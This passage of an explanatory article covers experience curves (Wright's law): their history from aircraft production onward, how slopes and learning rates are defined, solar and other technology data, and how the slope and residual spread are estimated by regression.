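# Fitting experience curves to past data and forecasting technology with them

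## What is an experience curve?

An experience curve relates the cost of a technology to the total amount produced so far. In many industries, the cost of a unit falls by roughly the same percentage each time that total doubles. The cost of solar modules, for example, has fallen by about 23% per doubling over four decades. Such data fall close to a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios. Forecasters extend the line to estimate what the technology will cost after further doublings.

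### From airplanes to other industries

Theodore Paul Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the pattern in 1936. He had begun the work in 1922, according to Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967). Wright plotted cost against the sequence number of the airplane. The points fell steeply and then flattened on ordinary paper, but formed a straight line on logarithmic paper. His evidence was thin by later standards. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* notes that his sequence numbers stopped short of 150 in one case and 40 in another. Thompson's *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (2012) finds that the idea was already in use in military procurement at least a decade earlier, and adds that Wright avoided calling his result a learning curve. Only one of Wright's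 three explanations for the fall in cost clearly involves an organisation learning, and the other two fit economies of scale just as well.

Wright's line described the average cost of all the airplanes built so far. J. R. Crawford, working from Second World War data, applied the same formula to the cost of each successive unit, and most later work follows him. *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's cost guidance, gives an example in which the first 10 units cost $100 each on average, the first 20 cost $90, and the first 40 cost $81. Units 11 to 20 must then have averaged $80 each, and units 21 to 40 $72. Both series fall by 10% per doubling, but the newest units cost less than the average of all units so far. An analyst who mixes up the two versions will therefore get the rate of decline right but the level of cost wrong.

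Wartime production provided far better data. In September 1941, Boeing's main Seattle plant used 142,837 hours of direct labour on each of the first production-version B-17 bombers. By August 1944 it used 15,316 hours per bomber, but the figure rose to 21,357 in December 1944 as the plant cut back production. Mishina fitted the classical curve to the monthly figures and found that labour per bomber fell by 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output. A curve of this kind cannot reproduce the rise in hours in late 1944, because cumulative output never falls.

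Other researchers found the pattern in shipbuilding, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors. The Boston Consulting Group coined the phrase "experience curve" in 1966, because its founder, Bruce Henderson, wanted to distinguish the behaviour of total cost from the older learning curve for labour hours. According to Henderson's *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, the evidence came from semiconductors, where one group of prices fell by about 25% per doubling after correction for inflation. He went on to claim, too strongly, that the effect appears in any business and any cost element. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier survey in which the great majority of rates lay between 5% and 40%, and notes that minerals and fossil fuels have shown almost no long-run decline in cost. Published curves also come disproportionately from technologies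 that improved, so the typical published rate probably overstates the rate for technology in general.

### The equation and its constants

The relation, often called Wright's law, is a power law:

cost = A · Z^ω

Z is experience, usually measured as the number of units made to date, though choosing what to count is itself a problem. A is the cost when Z equals 1, which in principle is the cost of the first unit. Records seldom go back that far, so A is usually extrapolated. The exponent ω, called the slope, determines how fast cost changes with experience, and it is negative when cost falls as experience grows.

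Taking logarithms of both sides turns the power into a product and the product into a sum:

log cost = log A + ω · log Z, or y = y0 + ωx

Here y is log cost, x is log experience, and y0 is log A, the line's height at x = 0. Changing units, from dollars to euros or from single modules to thousands, moves the line up, down or sideways but does not change ω. Changing the base of the logarithm does not change ω either, as long as both axes use the same base.

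Under this formula, cost falls by the same percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. When Z doubles, the cost becomes A · (2Z)^ω, which is 2^ω times the old cost, whatever the value of Z. Going from the first unit to the second therefore brings the same proportional saving as going from the millionth to the two-millionth, though the second step takes a million times as much additional production.

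### Slope, progress ratio and learning rate

The factor 2^ω is the progress ratio, the share of cost that remains after cumulative production doubles. The learning rate, 1 − 2^ω, is the share by which cost falls. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate ω = −0.38 for solar modules. Since 2^−0.38 ≈ 0.77, each doubling reduces a module's cost to about 77% of its previous level, a learning rate of about 23%. After four doublings, a sixteenfold rise in cumulative production, a module costs about 35% of what it did originally.

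The table converts several of their estimates. Its last column holds the residual spread, which comes into play further down.

| Technology | Slope ω | Progress ratio | Learning rate | Residual spread σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.849 | 0.56 | 44% | 0.226 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | −0.680 | 0.62 | 38% | 0.380 |
| Sodium chlorate (an industrial chemical) | −0.397 | 0.76 | 24% | 0.039 |
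| Solar modules | −0.380 | 0.77 | 23% | 0.145 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.206 | 0.87 | 13% | 0.080 |
| Wind turbines | −0.071 | 0.95 | 5% | 0.050 |

Writers often confuse the learning rate with the progress ratio, even in good papers. Lafond and colleagues, in their application to solar power, call 23% the "progress ratio", which would literally mean that modules lose 77% of their cost at every doubling. The word "slope" can also mislead. In the GAO's guidance it means the progress ratio, so an "80% slope" is a learning rate of 20% and an ω of −0.322. GAO's *Unit Formulation* gives an example with this slope, in which the first unit costs $1,000, the second $800, the third $702 and the fourth $640. Some authors put a minus sign into the formula and report the exponent as a positive number. When a paper is unclear, comparing its figure with the range of known rates usually settles which percentage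 it means, since a figure near 80% is almost certainly a progress ratio.

Engineers still use the formula for technologies with hardly any production history. For example, *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to the magnets and lasers of future fusion plants, with the learning rate as an explicit input with its own uncertainty.

Researchers have disputed how straight the line is since the 1950s. Asher (1956) examined the question in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US military. Colasuonno summarises one of the study's arguments, which is purely mathematical. If total cost is the sum of several components and follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, then every component must have the same slope. Components generally have different slopes. One set of factory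 records from 1952 gave an average progress ratio of 0.871 for machining and 0.754 for assembly. If the two start with equal shares of cost, assembly cost falls faster, machining comes to make up most of the total, and the progress ratio of the total rises from 0.81 at the first doubling to about 0.85 after ten. A short or noisy record would hide such a gentle bend. The straight line is best taken as an approximation over a limited range.

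### Performance in place of cost

Some technologies have a natural measure of performance but no obvious unit cost. If performance is the inverse of cost, such as watts per dollar instead of dollars per watt, its logarithm is −y, and the line becomes −y = −y0 − ωx. Only the signs change, so the slope of performance for solar modules is +0.38. The same line gives different percentage changes for cost and performance, because a cost that falls by 23%, to 77% of its old value, gives 1/0.77 ≈ 1.30 times as many watts per dollar, a gain of 30%.

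Other measures, such as a test score or a rating, are not the inverse of any cost. For these, analysts often use a semi-log form, in which performance itself is linear in the logarithm of investment:

performance = a + b · log(investment)

On a semi-log line, each doubling adds a fixed number of points, while under a power law it multiplies the score by a fixed factor. For example, suppose a hypothetical system scores 40 and gains 5 points at the first doubling. The semi-log line predicts a score of 60 after four doublings and 90 after ten. A power law with the same first step, a gain of 12.5%, predicts 64 and 130. The two would be hard to distinguish in noisy data over four doublings, but after ten their forecasts differ by 40 points. If the test's maximum score is 100, both lines will eventually predict impossible scores.

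The two forms are equivalent when the performance measure is already a logarithm. Chess ratings are an example, since equal steps in rating multiply the odds of winning by equal factors. If a chess rating is linear in the log of investment, the odds of winning therefore follow a power law in investment.

### The rival model

A simpler account leaves production out. In the time trend, cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

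y = y0 + μt

where t is the year and μ the yearly change in log cost. For solar modules μ is about −0.121, a fall of 11% a year. This generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. A time trend is also straight on a semi-log chart, with log cost on one axis and the calendar on the other, which makes it easy to confuse with the semi-log form above.

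*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) describes the time trend as a forecast of cost at a given date and Wright's law as a forecast of cost at a given cumulative production. If a government doubles its orders for a technology, Wright's law predicts that its cost will fall sooner, while the time trend forecast doesn't change. But when production grows at a steady exponential rate, the two forecasts are nearly the same, so past data give little help in choosing between the models.

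### Why a forecast needs the spread as well as the slope

Real costs never sit exactly on the fitted line. A residual is the actual value minus the value the line implies, measured here in log cost. In the solar data, cumulative production grew by about 0.318 a year in log terms, so with ω = −0.38 the line implies that log cost changes by −0.121 a year. If the cost instead stays flat for a year, the residual for that year is +0.121.

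Whether that miss is large depends on the residual spread σ, the standard deviation of the part of the yearly changes in log cost that the line doesn't explain. For solar modules σ is 0.145, so a flat year is unremarkable. For sodium chlorate σ is 0.039, so a residual of 0.121 would be about three times the usual size.

The same comparison can be expressed as a number, the likelihood, which is the probability (or, for continuous quantities, the probability density) that a given slope and spread assign to the observed data. If errors are bell-shaped, a spread of 0.145 gives the single residual of 0.121 a likelihood about 23 times as high as a spread of 0.039 does, because a miss that large should almost never happen under the smaller spread. A spread of 1.45 gives a likelihood about one-seventh as high as 0.145 does, because it distributes probability over too wide a range of outcomes. If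 errors are independent, the likelihood of the whole record is the product of the values for all the years, and the slope and spread that make it largest are the maximum-likelihood estimates. Gallant (1968), in *A Note on the Measurement of Cost/Quantity Relationships in the Aircraft Industry*, derived such estimates for aircraft, where costs typically come by production lot and the usual shortcut was to fit a line by least squares to the lots' average costs. The likelihood does not give the probability that the model is true.

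A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future cost with a stated probability. If the method is sound, about 95% of its 95% intervals will contain the actual cost. Suppose a solar module and a batch of sodium chlorate each cost $1.00 today, and experience with each grows for a year at its past rate. The fitted lines forecast costs of $0.89 for the module and $0.97 for the sodium chlorate next year. Counting only that year's shocks, the 95% intervals are $0.67 to $1.18 for the module and $0.90 to $1.04 for the sodium chlorate. Forecasting further ahead widens the intervals, as does accounting for error in the estimated slope.

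The two slopes are almost equal, but the forecasts support quite different decisions. Suppose a buyer will switch to either product if its price drops to $0.80 within the year. Based on the lines alone, neither price will fall that far. With the spread included, the module has roughly a one-in-four chance of reaching $0.80, and the chemical has almost none.

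## What should be measured as experience and as performance?

The slope of −0.38 for solar modules relates the price per watt of module capacity to the total number of watts that factories have made. Using a different quantity on either axis gives a different slope for the same history. In practice, the choice often depends on which records exist, and these rarely contain exactly the quantity the analyst wants.

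### Cost, price and performance

Any measure of performance can go on the vertical axis. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, use "performance curve" as the general term for a plot of any such measure against any measure of experience. *The experience curve theory and its application* (Samadi, 2018), a review of work on electricity generation, mentions curves for the thermal efficiency of coal plants and for the energy needed to manufacture a solar module. Most researchers use cost per unit, which requires them to define a unit.

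Wind power shows how much that decision matters. A 2000 book on experience curves by the International Energy Agency (IEA) gives two estimates for wind. The price of Danish turbines per kilowatt of capacity fell by only 4% per doubling between 1982 and 1997, while the cost of wind electricity per kilowatt-hour in the European Union fell by about 18% per doubling between 1980 and 1995. The two estimates cover different places and years, but much of the gap arose because developers learned to choose windier sites, match turbines to them and maintain them better, none of which lowers the price of a turbine. Samadi points out that a better design can also run for more hours at full power without costing less per kilowatt. A comparison of wind with coal therefore needs the cost per kilowatt-hour, which reflects these gains.

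Manufacturers seldom publish their costs, so most published curves use prices instead. The price is the cost multiplied by a markup, and taking logarithms gives

log price = log cost + log markup

A constant markup puts the price line above the cost line without changing its slope, which is why the IEA describes cost and price as parallel lines in a stable market. If the markup changes as experience grows, the two slopes differ. Suppose that cost falls by 20% per doubling, and that over four doublings new competitors force the markup down from 50% to 10%. The price then falls by about 26% per doubling. A forecaster who extends that rate over the next four doublings will predict a price about 27% too low if the markup stays at 10%. The forecast can also be too high, since a firm that sells below cost to win customers and raises its margin later will have a price that falls more slowly than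 its cost.

Solar module manufacturers have recently gone through a squeeze of this kind. Gaetan Masson's article *The industry is producing more than it can install*, in the trade publication PV Tech, describes them selling modules below production cost. The four largest lost $1.54 billion in half a year. The International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics, or ITRPV (2026), an annual report from the machinery association VDMA, attributes the steep 2024 price drop partly to overcapacity. Its fitted learning rate has risen from 24.9% to 25.8% to 26% over the last three editions. Some of that rise probably reflects manufacturers' losses rather than cheaper production. Prices rose by about 9% in 2025, after the Chinese authorities intervened in the market.

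Published learning rates for solar modules vary with the period and the measures used:

| Source | Period | Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 1976–1992 | Module price | Cumulative sales | 18% |
| Samadi | 1975–2015 | Average module price | Cumulative installed capacity | 22% |
| Lafond and colleagues | 41 years | Average selling price | Cumulative production | 23% |
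| ITRPV | 1976–2025 | Year-end price | Cumulative shipments | 26% |

Differences in the period covered probably account for much of the spread. When the IEA extended its series by five years, to 1997, its learning rate rose from 18% to 20%. The estimates also use different fitting methods.

### Inflation and changing products

Costs from different years need to be adjusted for inflation. If general prices rise by a fraction π each year and experience grows steadily at a rate r, leaving inflation in the data adds π/r to the slope of the experience curve. Solar's experience grew by 0.318 a year on average, so 3% inflation would add about 0.09 and make a learning rate of 23% look like 18%. The error is much larger for products whose experience grows slowly. Experience with primary aluminium grew by 0.092 a year, so the same inflation would add 0.33 to its slope of −0.206, and aluminium would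 seem to get about 9% more expensive with each doubling of experience.

The choice of price index matters for the same reason. Lafond and colleagues adjust solar prices for inflation with the US GDP deflator, which covers everything the economy produces, while ITRPV uses the US consumer price index. If one index rose 0.3 percentage points a year faster than the other, the slope would change by about 0.01 for solar and by 0.06 for a product whose experience grows by 5% a year.

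No general price index corrects for changes in the product itself. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, say that finding units that stay constant is a ubiquitous problem in technological forecasting. They give electricity as a favourable case, since a kilowatt-hour is the same in any year. Even so, electricity prices have come to include the cost of making coal and nuclear plants cleaner and safer, and a kilowatt-hour available only when the sun shines is worth less than one available on demand. Television sets are harder to compare over time, because a modern set does far more than an early one. Economists can adjust for this with hedonic regressions, which estimate how much each feature contributes to the price, but these need detailed data on features that few historical series include. Nagy and colleagues make a similar point about transistors, since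 one in a modern chip performs quite differently from the separate transistors sold decades earlier.

An early product may also fail to do its job. Yeh and Rubin (2011), in *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models*, trace the cost of scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from coal plants' exhaust. Reported costs rose as much as fivefold through the 1970s, as engineers redesigned scrubbers that had proved unreliable, and began to fall only in the 1980s. A curve fitted to the 1970s data would show costs rising with experience, but the cheap early scrubbers often didn't work as required, so their cost isn't really comparable with that of later ones.

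### Production or spending

The horizontal axis of an experience curve represents the knowledge an industry has gained, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers usually use cumulative production as a proxy because industries count what they make. For power plants, they have used total capacity, the number of plants and the total electricity generated.

Analysts also have to decide whose production to count. The IEA roughly estimates that the cost of solar electricity in the European Union fell by about 35% per doubling, far more than for modules on the world market. It gives two explanations. First, Europe started later than the United States and Japan and could import what they had learned, so its costs fell partly because of production that a European total leaves out. Second, installations shifted from remote sites to the grid, which made everything around the module cheaper.

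Smaller differences in how experience is counted matter less. According to ITRPV, manufacturers had shipped a total of 3,178 gigawatts of solar modules by the end of 2025, and 2,844 gigawatts had been installed. Some of the remaining modules were in warehouses or in transit. The two totals are about a sixth of a doubling apart, so using one instead of the other shifts the fitted line sideways. It would change the line's slope only if the ratio between the totals had changed a lot over the record.

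Cumulative spending is a different kind of measure, and it changes the slope even when the records are perfect. Way and colleagues note that Kenneth Arrow, the economist who brought learning by doing into economic theory in 1962, used investment, though most later work uses production. Suppose that cost follows the curve exactly from the first unit. Total spending S is then the sum of the costs of all units so far, which is the area under the curve:

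S = ∫ A · z^ω dz, from 0 to Z, = A · Z^(1+ω) / (1+ω)

The formula requires ω to be greater than −1, since otherwise the area near zero is infinite. Solving for Z gives the number of units that a given amount of spending buys:

Z = [(1+ω) · S/A]^(1/(1+ω))

Substituting this into cost = A · Z^ω gives

cost = A · [(1+ω) · S/A]^(ω/(1+ω))

Cost is therefore also a power law in spending, with the exponent ω/(1+ω) in place of ω. For solar modules the new exponent is −0.38/0.62 ≈ −0.61, and 2^−0.61 ≈ 0.65, so cost falls by about 35% for each doubling of spending, compared with 23% for each doubling of output. Because each unit is cheaper than the one before, doubling output raises total spending by only 54%, and total spending doubles only when output roughly triples.

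The gap is negligible for slow learners and huge for fast ones:

| Technology | Slope on output ω | Fall in cost per doubling of output | Exponent on spending | Fall in cost per doubling of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.849 | 44% | −5.62 | 98% |
| DRAM | −0.680 | 38% | −2.13 | 77% |
| Solar modules | −0.380 | 23% | −0.61 | 35% |
| Primary aluminium | −0.206 | 13% | −0.26 | 16% |
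| Wind turbines | −0.071 | 5% | −0.08 | 5% |

An analyst can convert an exponent φ estimated on spending back to the exponent on production with ω = φ/(1−φ). The two are easy to confuse, and the IEA corrected one such mistake. An earlier author had found that carbon dioxide emissions per unit of US economic output fell to 76% of their previous level with each doubling of cumulative emissions. Here emissions correspond to spending and economic output to production. The IEA converted the figure to 82% per doubling of cumulative economic output, and the formula gives the same result.

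*Endogenous learning for green hydrogen in a sector-coupled energy model for Europe* (2022) uses the same integral to calculate the total cost of building capacity as costs fall along the curve. The axis should generally match the decision, so a government with a target for installed capacity needs the slope on output, while one with a fixed budget needs the slope on spending. The IEA also defines a narrower quantity, learning investment, which counts only the part of the price above what a competing technology would cost. In 2000 it estimated that, at a progress ratio of 80%, solar modules needed another $60 billion of learning investment to compete with fossil fuels. The estimate was $40 billion at 78% and $120 billion at 82%.

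Spending has a statistical drawback as a measure of experience because it depends on price. If modules sell above the fitted line for a year, the point for that year moves up, and it also moves right because buyers paid more for the same modules. Manufacturers shipped 706 gigawatts of modules in 2025, almost the same as the 703 gigawatts they shipped in 2024, but spending on them, valued at year-end prices, rose by about 9%.

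Least squares assumes that the errors are unrelated to the quantity on the horizontal axis, but cumulative spending depends on price. For solar modules, spending has grown by roughly 0.19 a year in log terms, so the latest year makes up about 18% of the total. A price 10% above the line therefore raises cumulative spending by about 1.8%, if buyers take the same number of modules. High prices then coincide with larger increases in spending, which makes the fitted line too shallow. With solar's residual spread of 0.145, the error would be roughly 0.1 on an exponent of −0.61. It would be smaller if buyers purchased less when prices rose. When output data exist, it is usually safer to estimate the slope on output and convert it to a slope on spending.

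Sometimes they don't. AI systems, for example, have no obvious unit of output to count, and researchers use investment or computing power instead.

Cumulative spending on research and development (R&D) is another possible measure of experience, since much of an industry's knowledge comes from laboratories. According to the IEA, by the late 1990s governments in its member countries had spent twice as much on solar research as buyers had paid in learning investments. The IEA also cites Watanabe, who attributed more than 70% of the fall in the cost of Japanese solar cells between 1976 and 1990 to growth in the industry's stock of R&D knowledge. The IEA takes this as support for using cumulative output, which grew along with that stock and is much easier to observe. Yeh and Rubin point out that companies' research budgets are hard to obtain, and some researchers who do have the figures use R&D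 as a second variable alongside output.

### The missing early years

A cumulative total needs a starting point. Records often begin years after the first unit, and a sum that starts with the first recorded year leaves out everything made before it. Lafond and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that production had always grown at the average yearly rate g seen in the record. If output in the first recorded year is Q0, output was Q0/(1+g) one year earlier, Q0/(1+g)² two years earlier, and so on. The sum of all these terms is

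Z0 = Q0/g

Suppose output in the first recorded year is 100 units. Solar production grew by about 37% a year, so the correction gives Z0 = 100/0.37 ≈ 270 units of earlier experience, or about 2.7 years' output at the starting rate. Milk production grew by about 0.8% a year, which gives Z0 = 100/0.008 = 12,500 units, or 125 years' output.

The correction soon stops mattering for solar modules, because experience grows about 24-fold in the next ten years. For milk, it greatly raises the estimated learning rate. Over the 78 years of the milk record, the measure of cost fell to about a fifth of its starting value. With the correction, experience starts at 12,500 units and less than doubles in that time, so the estimated slope is −2.591, a learning rate of 83%. Without it, cumulative output would have grown about a hundredfold, and the same fall in cost would give a slope of about −0.33, a learning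 rate of 20%.

We can't learn much from either number about dairy farming, which is thousands of years old and didn't grow steadily for most of that time. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may not be meaningful for every product, but apply it to all of them for consistency. The correction does little harm to a forecast that assumes growth will continue as before. Multiplying milk's slope by the yearly growth of its experience gives a fall in cost of about 1.8% a year, close to the 2.0% that a time trend gives. But the correction would do a lot of harm if someone used the slope to estimate the effect of doubling cumulative milk production within a decade.

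Seven of the 51 technologies in their data have slopes steeper than −1, and production of all seven grew by about 6% a year or less. The conversion to spending fails for these technologies. Taken literally, such a slope means that an unlimited number of further units would cost only a finite amount in total, which is a good reason to distrust slopes this steep.

An older remedy lets the data decide how much earlier experience there was. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute, whose work Yeh and Rubin describe, added a constant B to the formula for aircraft:

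cost = A · (Z + B)^ω

B expresses the manufacturer's experience before production began as an equivalent number of units. With a learning rate of 20% and B = 10, the second unit costs only about 3% less than the first, while the ordinary formula predicts a saving of 20%. The curve is almost flat at first and straightens out once Z is much larger than B. The disadvantage is that B must also be estimated, and short records barely contain enough data to estimate two constants.

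### Lags and forgetting

Experience may take time to affect cost. Lafond and colleagues leave each year's production out of that year's experience, so a unit made this year can lower costs only from next year. They found that other ways of building the experience series made little difference overall. Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law forecast about as well with a one-year lag as without it.

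If experience grows at a steady rate r, delaying it by L years subtracts rL from every value of x. This shifts the line sideways without changing its slope, so smooth data contain almost no information about the length of the lag. The lag matters when growth changes abruptly. If a government doubles its orders this year, a forecaster who assumes no lag will expect the savings too early. For R&D the lag could well be longer, since a result has to get from the laboratory into a factory.

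Using cumulative production also assumes that an industry never loses experience. The standard counterexample is the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Its unit cost fell from 1972 to 1975. Lockheed then cut production, and the cost rose until it exceeded the price. Yeh and Rubin report the usual explanation, that the company had laid off many experienced workers and lacked them when production picked up again.

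A common way to include forgetting is to replace the cumulative total with a stock of knowledge K, which loses a fraction δ each year:

K(this year) = (1 − δ) · K(last year) + production(this year)

With δ = 0 this is ordinary cumulative production. If production has grown at a steady rate for a long time, K grows at that rate whatever δ is, so the slope is again the same and δ is hard to estimate from the data. The two versions differ when growth stops. With constant production and δ = 10%, the stock levels off at ten years' output and cost stops falling, while under the ordinary curve cost keeps falling slowly forever. If production stops, the stock shrinks by 10% a year, and with solar's slope the cost of a module would rise by about 4% a year. Depreciation could therefore explain a rise in cost after a cutback, like the one in Boeing's labour hours in late 1944. δ has to be estimated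 from industries that have slowed down or stopped, and few data sets contain many of them.

### The Performance Curve Database

Many of the slopes quoted so far, including those for transistors, DRAM and aluminium, come from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. The version Nagy and colleagues tested in 2013 holds yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, covering 10 to 39 years each. The technologies are grouped into chemicals, hardware, energy and other products such as beer.

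Nagy and colleagues collected whatever figures they could find in research articles, government reports and market research. They included a series if it had a cost or price and a production figure for every year over at least ten years, and if the product kept the same functional unit throughout. They say the data almost certainly contain significant measurement errors, and they rely on the number of series to keep those errors from all being in the same direction.

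Later papers use different selections from the database. Farmer and Lafond added a few series and removed near-duplicates, ending up with 66 technologies. For their tests they kept only the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, dropping crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity among others. This selection probably makes technology look more predictable than it is. Lafond and colleagues went down to 51, dropping DNA sequencing because it had no production data and electric ranges because their production hadn't grown, so calculating Q0/g would have meant dividing by zero.

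Chemicals dominate the collection. Many of the chemical series end at the same time because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. A typical slope from the database therefore describes mid-century industrial chemistry more than electronics or energy. Most of the series record costs and a few record prices, with no adjustment for quality. Farmer and Lafond considered putting everything into constant units but decided it would take too much work. Dropping every questionable series would have left them with little data. They tried removing various parts of the collection, and their main results hardly changed.

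Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) is a public copy of Farmer and Lafond's cost series, covering 1929 to 2013. It contains no production figures, so it can be used to fit a time trend but not an experience curve.

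## How are the slope and the residual spread estimated?

The slope of −0.38 and the residual spread of 0.145 for solar modules come from a regression on yearly changes in cost and experience. Most researchers before Lafond and colleagues ran the regression on the yearly values instead. On the same data, the two methods tend to give similar slopes but can give very different estimates of how precise the slope is.

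The table illustrates this with an invented example. Over five years, a technology's log experience grows by the amounts X, and its log cost changes by the amounts Y. The last two columns, x and y, are running totals of these changes from a starting year in which both are 0.

| Year | X | Y | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.35 | −0.16 | 0.65 | −0.26 |
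| 3 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.40 | −0.17 | 1.30 | −0.47 |
| 5 | 0.30 | −0.13 | 1.60 | −0.60 |

In ordinary units, experience grows about fivefold and a cost of $1.00 falls to $0.55.

### A line through the levels

In the level model, each year's log cost equals the value on a straight line plus a shock:

y_i = y0 + ω·x_i + ι_i

The index i runs over the n years in the record, six in the example. The shocks ι_i average zero and are independent of one another. Their standard deviation, σ_L, is a typical distance between a data point and the line. It differs from the residual spread σ, which describes yearly changes.

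Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. For a candidate line with intercept a and slope b, that sum is

Q(a, b) = Σ(y_i − a − b·x_i)²

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to a and b are both zero:

Σ(y_i − a − b·x_i) = 0

Σx_i·(y_i − a − b·x_i) = 0

The first equation gives a = ȳ − b·x̄, where the bars mark averages, so the line passes through the point of averages. Putting this into the second equation and solving for b gives the estimated slope (a hat marks an estimate):

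ω̂ = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(x_i − x̄)²

In the example, the numerator is −0.670 and Sxx is 1.812, so ω̂ = −0.370, which corresponds to a learning rate of 22.6%. The intercept is 0.005, almost exactly the starting cost.

The spread comes from what the line leaves over. The squared residuals add up to 0.00165, and the estimated variance is

σ̂_L² = Q/(n − 2)

which is 0.00165/4 = 0.00041, so σ̂_L = 0.020. The divisor is n − 2 because the line has two adjustable constants. Any two points fit a line perfectly and reveal nothing about the shocks, so only the other n − 2 points carry information about their size.

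To find out how far ω̂ may be from the true slope, replace y_i in the formula with y0 + ω·x_i + ι_i. Everything cancels except

ω̂ = ω + Σ(x_i − x̄)·ι_i / Sxx

The error is a weighted sum of the shocks. Since they are independent with variance σ_L², the variance of the sum is σ_L²/Sxx, and its square root is the standard error:

standard error of ω̂ = σ_L/√Sxx

The slope's standard error here is 0.020/1.346 = 0.015, or about 0.8 percentage points of learning rate in either direction. Carnegie Mellon University's *Simple Linear Regression Models, with Hints at Their Estimation* (2017) explains the formula as meaning that many well-separated points determine a slope better than a few points close together.

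*Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* fits its curves this way and estimates the uncertainty in the slope by bootstrapping, which means refitting the line to many random resamples of the data points. Resampling single points also treats the years as independent.

### The same line from the likelihood

Maximum likelihood starts from a fuller assumption, that the shocks follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The probability density of one observation, for a candidate line and a candidate spread s, is then

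(1/√(2πs²)) · exp(−(y_i − a − b·x_i)²/(2s²))

The logarithm of the product over all the years is a sum:

log L = −(n/2)·log 2π − n·log s − Q(a, b)/(2s²)

The constants a and b appear only in Q, which enters the likelihood with a minus sign. So for any spread, the line with the smallest sum of squares has the highest likelihood, and the two methods give the same slope and intercept.

They give different spreads. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives −n/s + Q/s³ = 0, or

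s² = Q/n

Maximum likelihood divides the sum of squared residuals by n, while least squares divides it by n − 2. In the example, this gives an s of 0.017 instead of 0.020. The maximum likelihood estimate is too small on average because the fitted line always lies closer to the points than the true line does. The difference hardly matters with 40 years of data, but with six, dividing by n lowers the estimated variance by a third. Farmer and Lafond avoid dividing by n because they fit their model to only five yearly changes at a time.

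Even the corrected spread is a rough estimate when the record is short. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Method of Maximum Likelihood for Simple Linear Regression* (2015) shows that Q/σ_L² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. With four degrees of freedom, a 95% confidence interval for the true spread runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. In the example, σ_L could plausibly be from 0.012 to 0.058.

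The match between the two methods depends on the assumptions behind the product above, which are that the noise is normal, equally large in every year, unrelated to x, and independent from one year to the next. For cost data, independence is usually the doubtful assumption.

### Why trending series mislead

Suppose that a material shortage pushes a product's cost above the line. If the shortage lasts, the cost will still be above the line next year, so the second point partly repeats the first. A formula that counts the two as separate evidence makes the slope look too certain. Lafond and colleagues recount that Womer and Patterson called such correlated residuals an important problem in 1983, and that Lieberman corrected for them in 1984.

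The usual warning sign is the Durbin–Watson statistic, which compares successive residuals e:

d = Σ(e_t − e_{t−1})² / Σe_t²

It is close to 2 when neighbouring residuals are unrelated and close to 0 when each is nearly a copy of the one before.

The worst case is a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous value plus a fresh shock, so that no shock wears off. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. At the 5% level, a valid test should find a relationship in about 5 of 100 pairs, but the usual test found one in 76 of 100. The t-statistic, which is the estimated slope divided by its standard error, averaged 4.5 in absolute value, where theory predicted 0.8. When they regressed the steps of the walks on each other, the test wrongly found a relationship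 in only 8 of 100 cases.

Economists call this a spurious regression, and Giles (2015), in *Illustrating spurious regressions*, notes that the problem grows with the sample. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), as the record gets longer, the t-statistic grows without limit, the Durbin–Watson statistic falls towards zero, and R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, stays well above zero.

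Two series that both trend over time can produce a high R² even if they are unrelated. Reed College's *Regression with Stationary Time Series* regresses attendance at American League baseball games on GDP and gets an R² of 0.939, because both series grew. Regressing yearly changes in attendance on yearly changes in GDP gives an R² of 0.005. An experience curve always relates two trending series, because cumulative production can only rise, so a high R² on a logarithmic chart is weak evidence that the two are related.

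A regression on levels is safe in one situation, when the two series are cointegrated. This means that each can wander without limit, but they stay close to a fixed line that relates them. The level model assumes this about cost and experience. If the assumption is true, the error in the estimated slope shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the record grows, instead of the usual 1/√n. Even then, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance*, the ordinary t-statistics can't be trusted unless the analyst has dealt with correlated residuals and with feedback from y to x.

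Lafond and colleagues checked for cointegration in their 51 technologies in three ways. First, in about half of the cases the level model's Durbin–Watson statistic was lower than its R², which is a common warning sign of spurious regression. Second, the residuals of the level model generally had a larger variance than those of a regression on changes, which is a reason to prefer the regression on changes under a test due to Harvey. Third, Dickey–Fuller tests on the level model's residuals generally found no sign that they tend to return to their average. All three results suggest a lack of cointegration, but the researchers don't present them as rigorous, because such tests are unreliable on short series and most of theirs have fewer than 20 years of data.

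### A line through the changes

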